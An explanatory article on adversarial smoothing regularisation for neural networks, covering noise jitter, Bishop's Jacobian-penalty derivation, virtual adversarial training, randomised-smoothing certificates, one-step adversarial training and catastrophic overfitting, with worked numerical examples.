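# Adversarial smoothing regularisation: training neural networks to keep predictions stable under worst-case input perturbations

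## What it means to keep a prediction stable

Adversarial smoothing regularisation is a family of methods for training neural networks so that small changes to the input make little difference to the output. At each training step, these methods search for a small change to an input that disturbs the network's prediction as much as possible, and add a penalty that grows with the disturbance. Training lowers this penalty along with the network's ordinary errors. The approach grew out of the 1990s practice of training on inputs with added random noise, and researchers now apply it to image classifiers, language models and chatbots. Some use it to reduce mistakes on new data and others to make a network hard to fool, and these two goals need different measurements.

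### Classifiers, losses and overfitting

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible label y. This probability is written p(y|x, θ), where θ (theta) stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters, inside the network. The input is also a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 of them, because each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Given such a picture, a classifier of pets might return 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog.

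Training requires a measure of how bad a prediction is. The standard choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the picture does show a cat, the prediction above has a loss of −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If the classifier had given the cat a probability of only 0.1, the loss would be 2.30. The average over the training examples is the training loss (also "cross-entropy" or "negative log-likelihood"). Training repeatedly computes how this average changes with each parameter and adjusts θ slightly to reduce it.

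A low training loss does not show that a network will predict well on new data, since the network could have memorised its examples. Engineers therefore hold back test data that is not used in training. When training error falls but test error is high, the network has overfitted. Hanada illustrates this with six points scattered around the curve y = x². A polynomial of degree five has six parameters, so it can pass through every point exactly, but it moves far from the curve outside the region of the data.

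Measures against this are called regularisation. A common one penalises large parameters, which discourages the large, cancelling values that produce the wild polynomial. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, object that it is hard to tell how such a penalty affects the output of a deep network, because the effect of a parameter in the first layer depends on all the layers after it. They instead penalise the output's sensitivity to the input directly. Their penalty does not depend on how the network is parameterised, as long as the predictions are the same.

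The polynomial is an imperfect guide to modern networks. Very large networks often have far more parameters than they need and still do well on new data, even though networks can reach zero training error on completely random labels. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the absence of overfitting in such networks as poorly understood. Regularisation can still lower test error, but the classical explanation for this is incomplete.

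### Why nearby inputs should share a label

Penalising a network's sensitivity to small input changes makes sense only if those changes barely affect the right answer. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), a textbook chapter, assumes that if two inputs are close, their outputs should be close too. It adds that without some such assumption, nobody could generalise from a finite training set to the unlimited number of cases outside it. Miyato and colleagues trace the belief to physics, where smooth equations describe most natural systems.

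The assumption becomes more useful when labels are scarce. Labelled data are inputs that come with the correct answer, usually supplied by a person. Unlabelled data are inputs alone, and they are often easy to collect. Semi-supervised learning uses both, and it relies on the slightly stronger assumption that two nearby inputs in a region where data are plentiful should share a label. A label can then spread along a chain of neighbours. If *a* is close to *b* and *b* is close to *c*, the label of *a* is evidence about the label of *c*, even when *a* and *c* are far apart.

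In handwritten digit recognition, for example, an image on the border between "0" and "1" would look like a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes. The border should therefore run through a region with few images, and unlabelled digits help locate that region.

The belief that similar inputs should have similar outputs can be wrong. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) gives the example of molecules, where a small change in structure can greatly alter chemical properties. If the distribution of inputs carries no information about the labels, unlabelled data don't improve predictions and may make them worse.

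### Measuring small changes

"Small" and "close" need definitions. Let r be the perturbation, the vector of numbers added to x. Its L2 norm is its ordinary length, which for r = (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its L-infinity norm is the size of its largest entry, here 4. In two dimensions the L2 norm is at most √2 times the L-infinity norm, but in many dimensions it can be much larger. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 entries between 0 and 1. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1 and the L2 norm is 2.8. A limit on the size of r therefore has to specify the norm.

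The gradient of a function lists its slope with respect to each input and points in the steepest uphill direction. *Matrix Calculus (for Machine Learning and Beyond)* (Bright, Edelman and Johnson, 2025) works through the function x₁² + x₂² at the point (3, 4), where its value is 25 and its gradient is (6, 8). For a step of (0.001, 0.002), the gradient predicts a rise of 6 × 0.001 + 8 × 0.002 = 0.022, and the true rise is 0.022005. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The methods described here also use the *input gradient*, the slope of a quantity with respect to x while θ stays fixed.

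A classifier has several outputs, so its slopes fill a table. This is the Jacobian, J, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Consider a toy classifier with two inputs that gives the label "cat" the probability

p(cat|x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(3x₁ + 4x₂))

and gives "dog" the rest. At x = (0, 0) both probabilities are 0.5. The Jacobian there has the rows (0.75, 1) for cat and (−0.75, −1) for dog. A step r = (0.06, 0.08), whose L2 norm is 0.1, should by this reckoning raise the cat probability by 0.125, and in fact raises it to 0.622. A step r = (0.08, −0.06) has exactly the same length and changes nothing at all. Everything depends on the direction.

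To say how far a whole prediction has moved, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

D[p, q] = Σ p(y) ln (p(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over the labels. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Between the toy classifier's predictions before and after the step (0.06, 0.08) it is 0.031. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since the order matters: from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and in the other direction 0.51.

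The last concept is curvature, which is described by the Hessian, H, the table of second derivatives. The same MIT course's OpenCourseWare notes explain that the Hessian is also the Jacobian of the gradient. For the toy classifier, the KL divergence between the predictions at x = (0, 0) and x + r is a function of r. Its Hessian at r = 0 has the rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4).

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction. An eigenvector keeps its direction and changes only in length, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Here (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3.75, 5), so its eigenvalue is 6.25, and (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0, 0), so its eigenvalue is 0. A small step of length ε along an eigenvector raises the divergence by about half the eigenvalue times ε². For ε = 0.1 and the larger eigenvalue, this gives 0.031, which agrees with the direct calculation. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue,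 called the dominant eigenvector, is therefore the most damaging direction for very small steps. The central difficulty of virtual adversarial training is that the slope of this divergence is zero at r = 0, so methods use its curvature instead.

### The common template

With these pieces, nearly all the methods fit one formula. Training looks for the θ that minimises

loss + α × average of D[p(·|x), p(·|x + r)], with the norm of r at most ε.

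The dot stands for all the labels at once. The second part is the smoothing penalty, and α (alpha) sets its weight relative to the loss. Both parts are needed. A classifier that gave each of ten labels a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, would have a smoothing penalty of zero but be useless. The loss term rules out such a classifier, because its loss would be 2.30 on every labelled example.

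Methods differ in four choices, and the choice of r gets the most attention. *Random perturbation training* picks the direction of r at random. Other methods search for a harmful direction by following a gradient for one step, by taking several steps uphill and returning to the permitted region after each (projected gradient ascent), or by approximating the dominant eigenvector. The multi-step search is usually abbreviated PGD, for projected gradient descent, which is the same procedure run downhill. Searching takes extra computation at every training step, so it is worthwhile only if it improves on random noise. In semi-supervised learning, all these methods are called consistency regularisation. *SuperCM* (2025) likewise divides them into methods that apply random alterations to an input and virtual adversarial training, which computes the perturbation that changes the prediction most.

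KL divergence is the common choice of distance D for classifiers. A network that outputs a list of features instead of probabilities needs another distance, such as the squared difference between the two lists.

Methods also differ in what they compare the perturbed prediction with. *Adversarial training* uses the correct label, which replaces p(·|x) in the formula, while *virtual adversarial training* (VAT) uses the model's own prediction at the unperturbed input. In the toy classifier, if the true label at (0, 0) is "cat", the harmful direction for adversarial training is (−0.6, −0.8), towards "dog", and a step in the opposite direction would improve the prediction. Under VAT, both steps are equally bad because they move the prediction equally far from where it was.

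VAT needs no labels, so the average in its penalty can include unlabelled inputs. However, the penalty preserves the model's current predictions even when they are wrong. If the prediction at x is wrong, the penalty spreads the mistake to the neighbours of x, and only the loss on labelled examples can correct it. Miyato and colleagues justify using the model's prediction in place of the true label by arguing that the two should be close when there are many labelled examples. This argument is weaker when labels are few, which is when the method is most attractive.

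The radius ε sets the size of the perturbations under which the prediction should stay stable. The penalty hardly constrains the model if ε is too small. If ε is too large, x + r may have a different correct label from x or be unlike any input found in practice, and the model then uses capacity to keep its predictions constant where they should not be.

### Inputs that are not continuous

All of this assumes that adding a small r to x gives a meaningful input. That holds for pixels, since a brightness of 0.50 can become 0.53, but not for words. A computer can number the words of a dictionary 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there is no word 512.03, and word 513 may be unrelated to word 512. Without intermediate values there are also no derivatives, so a gradient search can't work.

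Language models avoid this problem in their first layer, which uses a table with one row for every word or word fragment. Each row is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, called an embedding vector. These numbers are set during training, and words used in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. The rest of the network works only with the vectors. If each word had two numbers, with "good" as (0.9, 0.2) and "great" as (0.8, 0.3), then (0.87, 0.24) would also be a valid input to the next layer, and the network's output would have a derivative there as it does anywhere else.

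However, (0.87, 0.24) is probably not the vector of any word, so no user could type it. Stability around embedding vectors is therefore a proxy for stability under changes of wording, and experiments must test whether the first leads to the second.

### Fewer mistakes, or harder to fool

Success can mean either of two different results. *Generalisation* is a lower error rate on unaltered test data, and *robustness* is a low error rate when an adversary picks the perturbation. Hanada's examples of adversarial perturbations include custom-made glasses that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as somebody else, and a stop sign altered so that people still read it correctly but a car's network classifies it as a speed limit sign.

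A classifier's test error can differ widely from its error under worst-case perturbations. Suppose a classifier gets 980 of 1,000 test images right, but for 600 of those 980 there is some perturbation within ε that changes its answer. Its test error is 2 per cent, but its error against an adversary who always finds such a perturbation is 62 per cent. Test error depends on the inputs that happen to occur, and damaging perturbations may almost never occur by chance. A smoothing penalty may reduce both errors, or reduce one and raise the other. For instance, a large ε may make the classifier more resistant to attack but raise its test error by blurring distinctions it needs to classify ordinary images.

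Robustness is harder to measure than accuracy. Measuring accuracy only requires counting errors on a fixed test set, but the error rate under attack also depends on how good the attack is. An adversary who can compute the network's derivatives can find a perturbation that changes the prediction much more easily than one who sees only the network's answers, and if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A measured error rate under attack is therefore a lower bound on the error rate the best adversary could cause, and it holds only for the norm and radius used in the test.

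## Training on inputs with Gaussian noise

An early way to smooth a network was to add fresh random noise to each input every time training used it, while leaving the label unchanged. Engineers called this jitter. Training then uses many slightly displaced copies of each example, so the network has to give similar outputs for inputs near it. Reed, Oh and Marks (1992), in *Regularization using jittered training data*, showed that the network then learns a blurred version of the target. For example, where the target jumps from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise turns the jump into a gradual rise. They also showed that for small noise, jitter amounts to adding a penalty on the network's derivatives.

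Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, show the effect in two dimensions. They deliberately overtrained a network with 671 weights on only 31 points, and it learned a very contorted boundary between the classes. When they trained the same network for the same time, from the same starting weights, but added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the inputs, the boundary was much smoother. They compared the shapes of the boundaries and not the error on new data, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the benefit.

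### Bishop's derivation

The standard account of what the noise does comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. (Tikhonov regularisers are penalties on squared derivatives.) Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². Add a noise vector r whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². If r is small, then

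y(x + r) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ rᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Putting this into the squared error and keeping everything up to second order in r adds three terms to the original error:

(y − t) Σᵢ rᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ (Σᵢ rᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ)² + ½ (y − t) Σᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Now average over the noise. The term that is linear in r disappears, because each rᵢ has mean zero. Products of two different entries, such as r₁r₂, also average to zero, because the entries are independent. Only the squares rᵢ² survive, each with average σ². This leaves

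average noisy error ≈ ½(y − t)² + (σ²/2) [ Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ² ].

(Bishop's printed formula has half this coefficient on the second-derivative term. It is a slip without consequences, since the term is about to drop out.)

We can check the formula with the function y = x² at x = 1, where the slope and second derivative are both 2. If the target is 1, the network is exactly right, so the second-derivative term is zero and the formula gives an increase in error of 2σ². For σ = 0.1 this is 0.02, and the exact increase is 0.02015. For σ = 1 the formula gives 2, but the exact increase is 3.5, so the formula is accurate only when the noise is small.

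If the target is 5 instead, the bracket becomes 4 − 8 = −4, and noise lowers the error by 2σ². This is why we can't just remove the noise and minimise the bracket directly. Wherever the output is below the target, a sharper upward bend makes the bracket smaller, without limit. The true noisy error is an average of squares and can't go below zero, so the problem comes entirely from cutting the expansion off at second order. Training on second derivatives also takes a lot of computation.

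Bishop's main contribution was to show that the awkward term does not matter at the optimum. Averaged over examples with the same x but different targets, the term is proportional to y(x) minus the mean target at x. The network that minimises squared error outputs that mean, and adding a penalty of size σ² moves the best output by an amount of order σ². The term also has its own factor of σ², so it is of order σ⁴, which is negligible. The individual errors need not be small. If half the targets at x are 0 and half are 2, an output of 1 misses each target by 1, but the term still averages to zero.

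For a network with several outputs, what remains is

(σ²/2) Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

which is σ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J. The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm of J, written ‖J‖_F. This penalty is never negative and involves only first derivatives, so a training algorithm can minimise it directly, without any noise.

The argument needs small noise, a large data set, and a network that is flexible enough to reach the mean target and has come close to doing so. Early in training the network is still far from the mean target, and noise and the Jacobian penalty can then push the weights in different directions. Bishop claims only that the two objectives have the same minimum, so they can differ elsewhere. The large-data condition also matters because in most real data sets each x occurs once, with one label, so being "close to the mean target" just means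 fitting the training labels. As Reed and Marks point out, noise also flattens the network only around the training points, whereas classical regularisation usually penalises the slope everywhere.

### From squared error to KL divergence

Bishop repeated the calculation for the cross-entropy loss on outputs between 0 and 1. The same argument removes the second derivatives, and each squared slope now has weight 1/(y(1 − y)). For the toy cat-and-dog classifier at x = (0, 0), the slopes of the cat probability are 0.75 and 1, and the weight is 1/0.25 = 4. The weighted sum is 4 × (0.5625 + 1) = 6.25. This equals the *trace* of H, the Hessian of the KL divergence worked out earlier for this classifier. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries (here 2.25 + 4), and it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

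They agree because, for small r, the smoothing penalty D[p(·|x), p(·|x + r)] is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where rᵀHr = Σᵢⱼ rᵢHᵢⱼrⱼ. There is no (y − t) term because the two predictions are identical at r = 0, so this derivation needs neither labels nor a model near the optimum.

Now let r have a fixed length ε and a random direction in d dimensions, so that r = εu with u a random vector of length 1. The squared entries of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Products of different entries average to zero by symmetry. The average penalty is therefore

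ε² trace(H) / (2d).

In the toy classifier with ε = 0.1, the average is 0.0156, half the worst-case value of 0.031. Gaussian noise with variance σ² per entry has an average squared length of dσ², and substituting this for ε² gives σ² trace(H)/2, which matches Bishop's result.

Every eigenvalue has the same weight in this formula, so reducing any of them by 1, including the largest, lowers the penalty by ε²/(2d). Raising α strengthens the whole penalty but doesn't change their relative weights. In high dimensions, a random step also seldom points close to the most damaging direction.

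Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016) found in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* that, for small Gaussian noise, the average squared distance between a network's outputs at x and at a randomly perturbed x is the noise variance times ‖J‖_F². Random perturbations can therefore be used to estimate the Jacobian penalty without computing the Jacobian. If the outputs are the means of Gaussian distributions with a fixed variance, the KL divergence is this squared distance divided by twice that variance. For a classifier, trace(H) is also a sum of squared Jacobian entries, with each label's row weighted by 1/p(y|x).

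In their analysis, random noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues and VAT penalises the largest. They also note two practical advantages of a separate penalty over plain jitter. It can use unlabelled inputs, and engineers can set its weight α separately from the noise level, which is jitter's only setting. Their paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

### What extra samples buy

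A training step normally draws one random r per input, and a single draw can be far from the average. The general problem of estimating a trace from random vectors has its own literature. Avron and Toledo, in *Randomized Algorithms for Estimating the Trace of an Implicit Symmetric Positive Semi-Definite*, analyse estimators that average zᵀAz over M random vectors z, all of which give the trace of A correctly on average. For directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, the variance of a single penalty estimate is

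ε⁴ / (2d(d + 2)) × [ trace(H²) − trace(H)²/d ].

If all the eigenvalues are equal, the bracket is zero and one sample is enough, because every direction has the same effect. The estimate is noisiest when a single eigenvalue accounts for the whole trace. In that case, with 784 input dimensions, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.4 times its mean. Most samples fall well below the mean, and a few fall far above it.

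Averaging M independent draws divides the standard deviation by √M, so reducing it to 10 per cent of the mean takes about 200 draws in this case. More generally, *Optimal Sketching for Trace Estimation* states that this simple estimator needs on the order of 1/e² random vectors for a relative error of e, while a newer variance-reduced method needs only about 1/e.

Each extra noise draw per example requires another pass through the network, which is often not worth the computation because a batch of 100 training examples already contains 100 independent directions, and later steps add more. Extra draws give a steadier estimate of the trace, but averaging more of them doesn't turn it into an estimate of the largest eigenvalue.

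Computing time was a much more serious problem in the 1990s. In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (October 1992), Reed, Marks and Oh computed how a network with only three hidden units responds on average to noisy inputs, using 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a grid. This took a 20 MHz personal computer about 20 hours. They found that for networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, rescaling the hidden units gives nearly the same answer in a few seconds, though the shortcut isn't exact for deeper networks.

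### A provable radius from noisy predictions

Unlike a worst-case search, random noise makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain length changes the prediction. This method is called randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

They start from any classifier f and build a second one, g, which works by vote. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each of them and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input within an L2 distance of

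R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for a vote of 90 to 10 and 1.16 for a vote of 99 to 1.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. An adversary who shifts x by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ loses the most votes. Its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given position. This stays above one half, and so the answer stays the same for every such classifier, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is R when p_B = 1 − p_A. The bound is the best possible, because for any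 longer δ there is some f with the same vote shares for which the answer changes.

The theorem doesn't assume that f is smooth or that the noise is small, so it covers cases that Bishop's expansion can't. In practice the noise is much larger than the radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the radii are around 1. (A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 of those values by 8 brightness levels out of 255.) An ordinary network fails on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f with Gaussian noise of the same σ, which is the old jitter procedure with much more noise.

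Certification takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound on it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. The largest radius the method can certify grows slowly with the number of samples. Even if every copy gets the same label, it is only about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. One ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that all 50,000 test images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, and Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500.

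Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It has risen considerably on ImageNet since 2019:

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | Probabilistic |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | Probabilistic |

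The newer figures come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Their system cleans the noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then classifies the result. The cleaning is imperfect, so they fine-tuned the classifier on noise that a gradient step had adjusted to make it fail. This gave 74 per cent at radius 0.5 and 40 per cent at radius 2.0, compared with 68 and 39 per cent for fine-tuning on purely random noise. They certified only 100 images, so the gap at radius 2.0 is a single image and means little. Still, the result suggests that training on adversarial noise can help even when the final guarantee rests on random noise.

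The main alternative limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that such a network provides a certificate in a single pass, without randomness. The weakness of this approach is its accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used a network of two billion parameters and reached 22.4 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 and 41 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. They still argue that even a 0.1 per cent rate of false certificates rules out randomised smoothing where security is critical.

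With either method, the certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that the prediction may still be wrong. A classifier that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can certify "dog" over a large radius.

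## Adversarial training with one gradient step

Training on noisy inputs penalises the average effect of a small perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that the worst-case effect can be far larger. They changed image classifiers' predictions by altering images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and called the altered images *adversarial examples*.

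For each image x, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" looked for the shortest perturbation r that made the network classify x + r as a chosen wrong label l, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. Finding the exact r is hard in general, so the paper approximated it by minimising c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The first term keeps the perturbation short and the second pushes the prediction towards l. The paper used L-BFGS, an optimiser that takes many steps and estimates the curvature from successive gradients, and repeated the search for different values of c, so each adversarial example needed many passes through the network.

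The search succeeded on every network and image tested. One set of experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A typical change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to make two small networks misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in either network. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, left 51 per cent of images correctly classified.

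Szegedy and colleagues also trained a network on a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error was below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a network trained with only a penalty on large weights. The network improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and the search took so much computation that wider experiments were difficult.

### The best step on a linear loss

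Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one calculation. Let g be the input gradient of the loss on the correct label. For small r,

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r,

where g·r = Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ. Since loss(x) is fixed, the best perturbation is the one that makes g·r as large as possible, and this depends on the norm.

Under an L2 limit, g·r equals ‖g‖ ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when r points along g and has the full length ε, so

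r = ε g/‖g‖,

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖. Under an L-infinity limit, each entry of r can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The product gᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one, so

r = ε sign(g),

and the predicted rise is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues named this second step the fast gradient sign method, usually abbreviated FGSM. It changes every pixel by the full ε, even those that barely matter, because under this norm a change to one pixel leaves no less for the others.

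In the toy cat-and-dog classifier at x = (0, 0), the loss on "cat" has the gradient (−1.5, −2). With ε = 0.1, the L2 step is (−0.06, −0.08). The formula predicts that this step raises the loss by 0.25, and the true rise is 0.28. The sign step is (−0.1, −0.1), with a predicted rise of 0.35 and a true rise of 0.41. The predictions are slightly too low, but each step is the worst one allowed, because the loss depends only on the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and grows as that score falls. In a deep network, the gradient can change between x and x + r, so a single step may miss the worst perturbation.

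The method also needs a nonzero gradient. The loss on a label normally has one, because some small change to the input nearly always makes the correct label less likely. In the toy classifier the gradient is −(1 − p)(3, 4), where p is the probability of "cat". This gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, but its direction stays the same, and both formulas ignore its length. A smoothing penalty without labels has zero gradient at r = 0, because it is at its minimum there.

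### The MNIST experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at x + ε sign(g), recomputing g at each training step. On MNIST, they used ε = 0.25 with pixel values from 0 to 1. This would be a large change to a photograph, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the perturbed digits.

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the test error of a network that already used dropout, which switches off random units during training, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14 per cent. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782 per cent over five runs. The test set has 10,000 images, so the improvements amount to ten fewer mistakes for the first network and about 36 fewer for the larger one.

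The effect on robustness was much larger. Under the one-step attack, the error fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained control networks on images with random noise of the same size, which gave almost no protection. Adding +ε or −ε to each pixel at random gave an error of 86.2 per cent under the attack, and noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε gave 90.4 per cent. They report that noise did not reproduce the improvement on ordinary test images either, but they give no figures, so the controls are much better evidence about robustness than about generalisation.

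They also compared adversarial training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and score w·x + b, the worst sign step reduces y(w·x + b) by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. (The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign on this term for one of the two labels.) Because this reduction happens inside the loss, it matters little once the classifier is confidently right, whereas an ordinary weight penalty is added outside the loss and applies however confident the classifier is. On MNIST, even a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer's weights kept the training error above 5 per cent.

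### Why random noise does so little

The controls failed because an image has many dimensions. Suppose a model computes a linear score Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ on 784 pixels, with weights that all have the same size w but different signs. The sign step changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, so the effects add up and the score moves by 784εw. If each pixel instead changes by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √784 × εw, or 28εw. The sign step thus moves the score 28 times as far as typical noise of the same size per pixel.

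Drawing more noise samples does not close this gap. The chance that random signs move the score in the harmful direction even half as far as the sign step does is less than 1 in 10⁴². Larger noise would close the gap, but it would have to change each pixel by about 7, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match a sign step of 0.25.

The ratio grows with the size of the image and is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. The total effect of the sign step grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each pixel stays too small to notice.

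The argument also works for the L2 norm. For a random direction u of length 1, the average of (w·u)² is ‖w‖²/784, or 1/784 of its maximum, whatever the weights are. The trace formula for noise penalties gives the same fraction when there are 784 inputs and only one non-zero eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues were equal, random noise would do as well as any search, so the advantage of searching depends on how concentrated the sensitivity is in a few directions.

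Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to non-linear classifiers. They showed that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the label, where d is the number of inputs. An adversary who can choose any direction within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the shortest one. When m is 1 per cent of d, this factor is 10, so even a very restricted search is far more damaging than noise.

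Their proof requires the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, to be nearly flat. The curvature it allows is proportional to m/d, so the condition is strictest for purely random noise. They tested the formula on four combinations of network and data set, with 1,000 images each and m between d/100 and d. The measured distances were on average at most 10 per cent above the prediction. They didn't test purely random noise, which is a single random direction, and the evidence that real boundaries are flat enough comes from two-dimensional slices. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later derived bounds for other types of noise and found that these also predicted the behaviour of image classifiers accurately.

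### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training needs the correct label of every input, so it cannot use unlabelled data. It can also fail without the training loss showing it. The 17.9 per cent error on MNIST came from the same one-step attack used in training, and a network can resist that attack while other perturbations within ε still cause errors.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the sudden form of this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an L-infinity radius of 8/255, or eight brightness levels. A network trained with plain sign steps correctly classified 85.18 per cent of unaltered test images, but 0.00 per cent under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random starting points.

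The collapse is abrupt. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which it happened at about the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Monitoring only the one-step attack would have made the network seem much more robust.

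The sign step is the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays nearly constant between x and x + r. Training measures the loss only at the end of the step, so a network can lower its training loss by learning a curved loss surface, on which the loss rises partway along the step and falls again by the end. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255. The network was still accurate under a step of 6/255, but its accuracy fell sharply under a step of 2/255.

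*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples appear during training before the collapse. The gradient step lowers the loss on these examples instead of raising it. The perturbation also depends on the correct label, so it can give the network a clue to that label. This fits *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), which likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern.

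Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the network's weights through the collapse, which took only about 75 batches. The running average of the weights stayed robust. Moving from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5 per cent but removed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness. Because the training loss is almost flat along this path, minimising it does little to bring the weights back towards the average.

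### Remedies

Wong and colleagues began each step from a random point within the permitted region instead of from x. This raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.01 per cent, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06 per cent. With a step of 16/255, the network collapsed again. They describe the method as equal in effectiveness to multi-step training, but their own multi-step network reached 50.69 per cent with the same engineering shortcuts, and took 69 minutes to train, compared with 12 for the single-step network.

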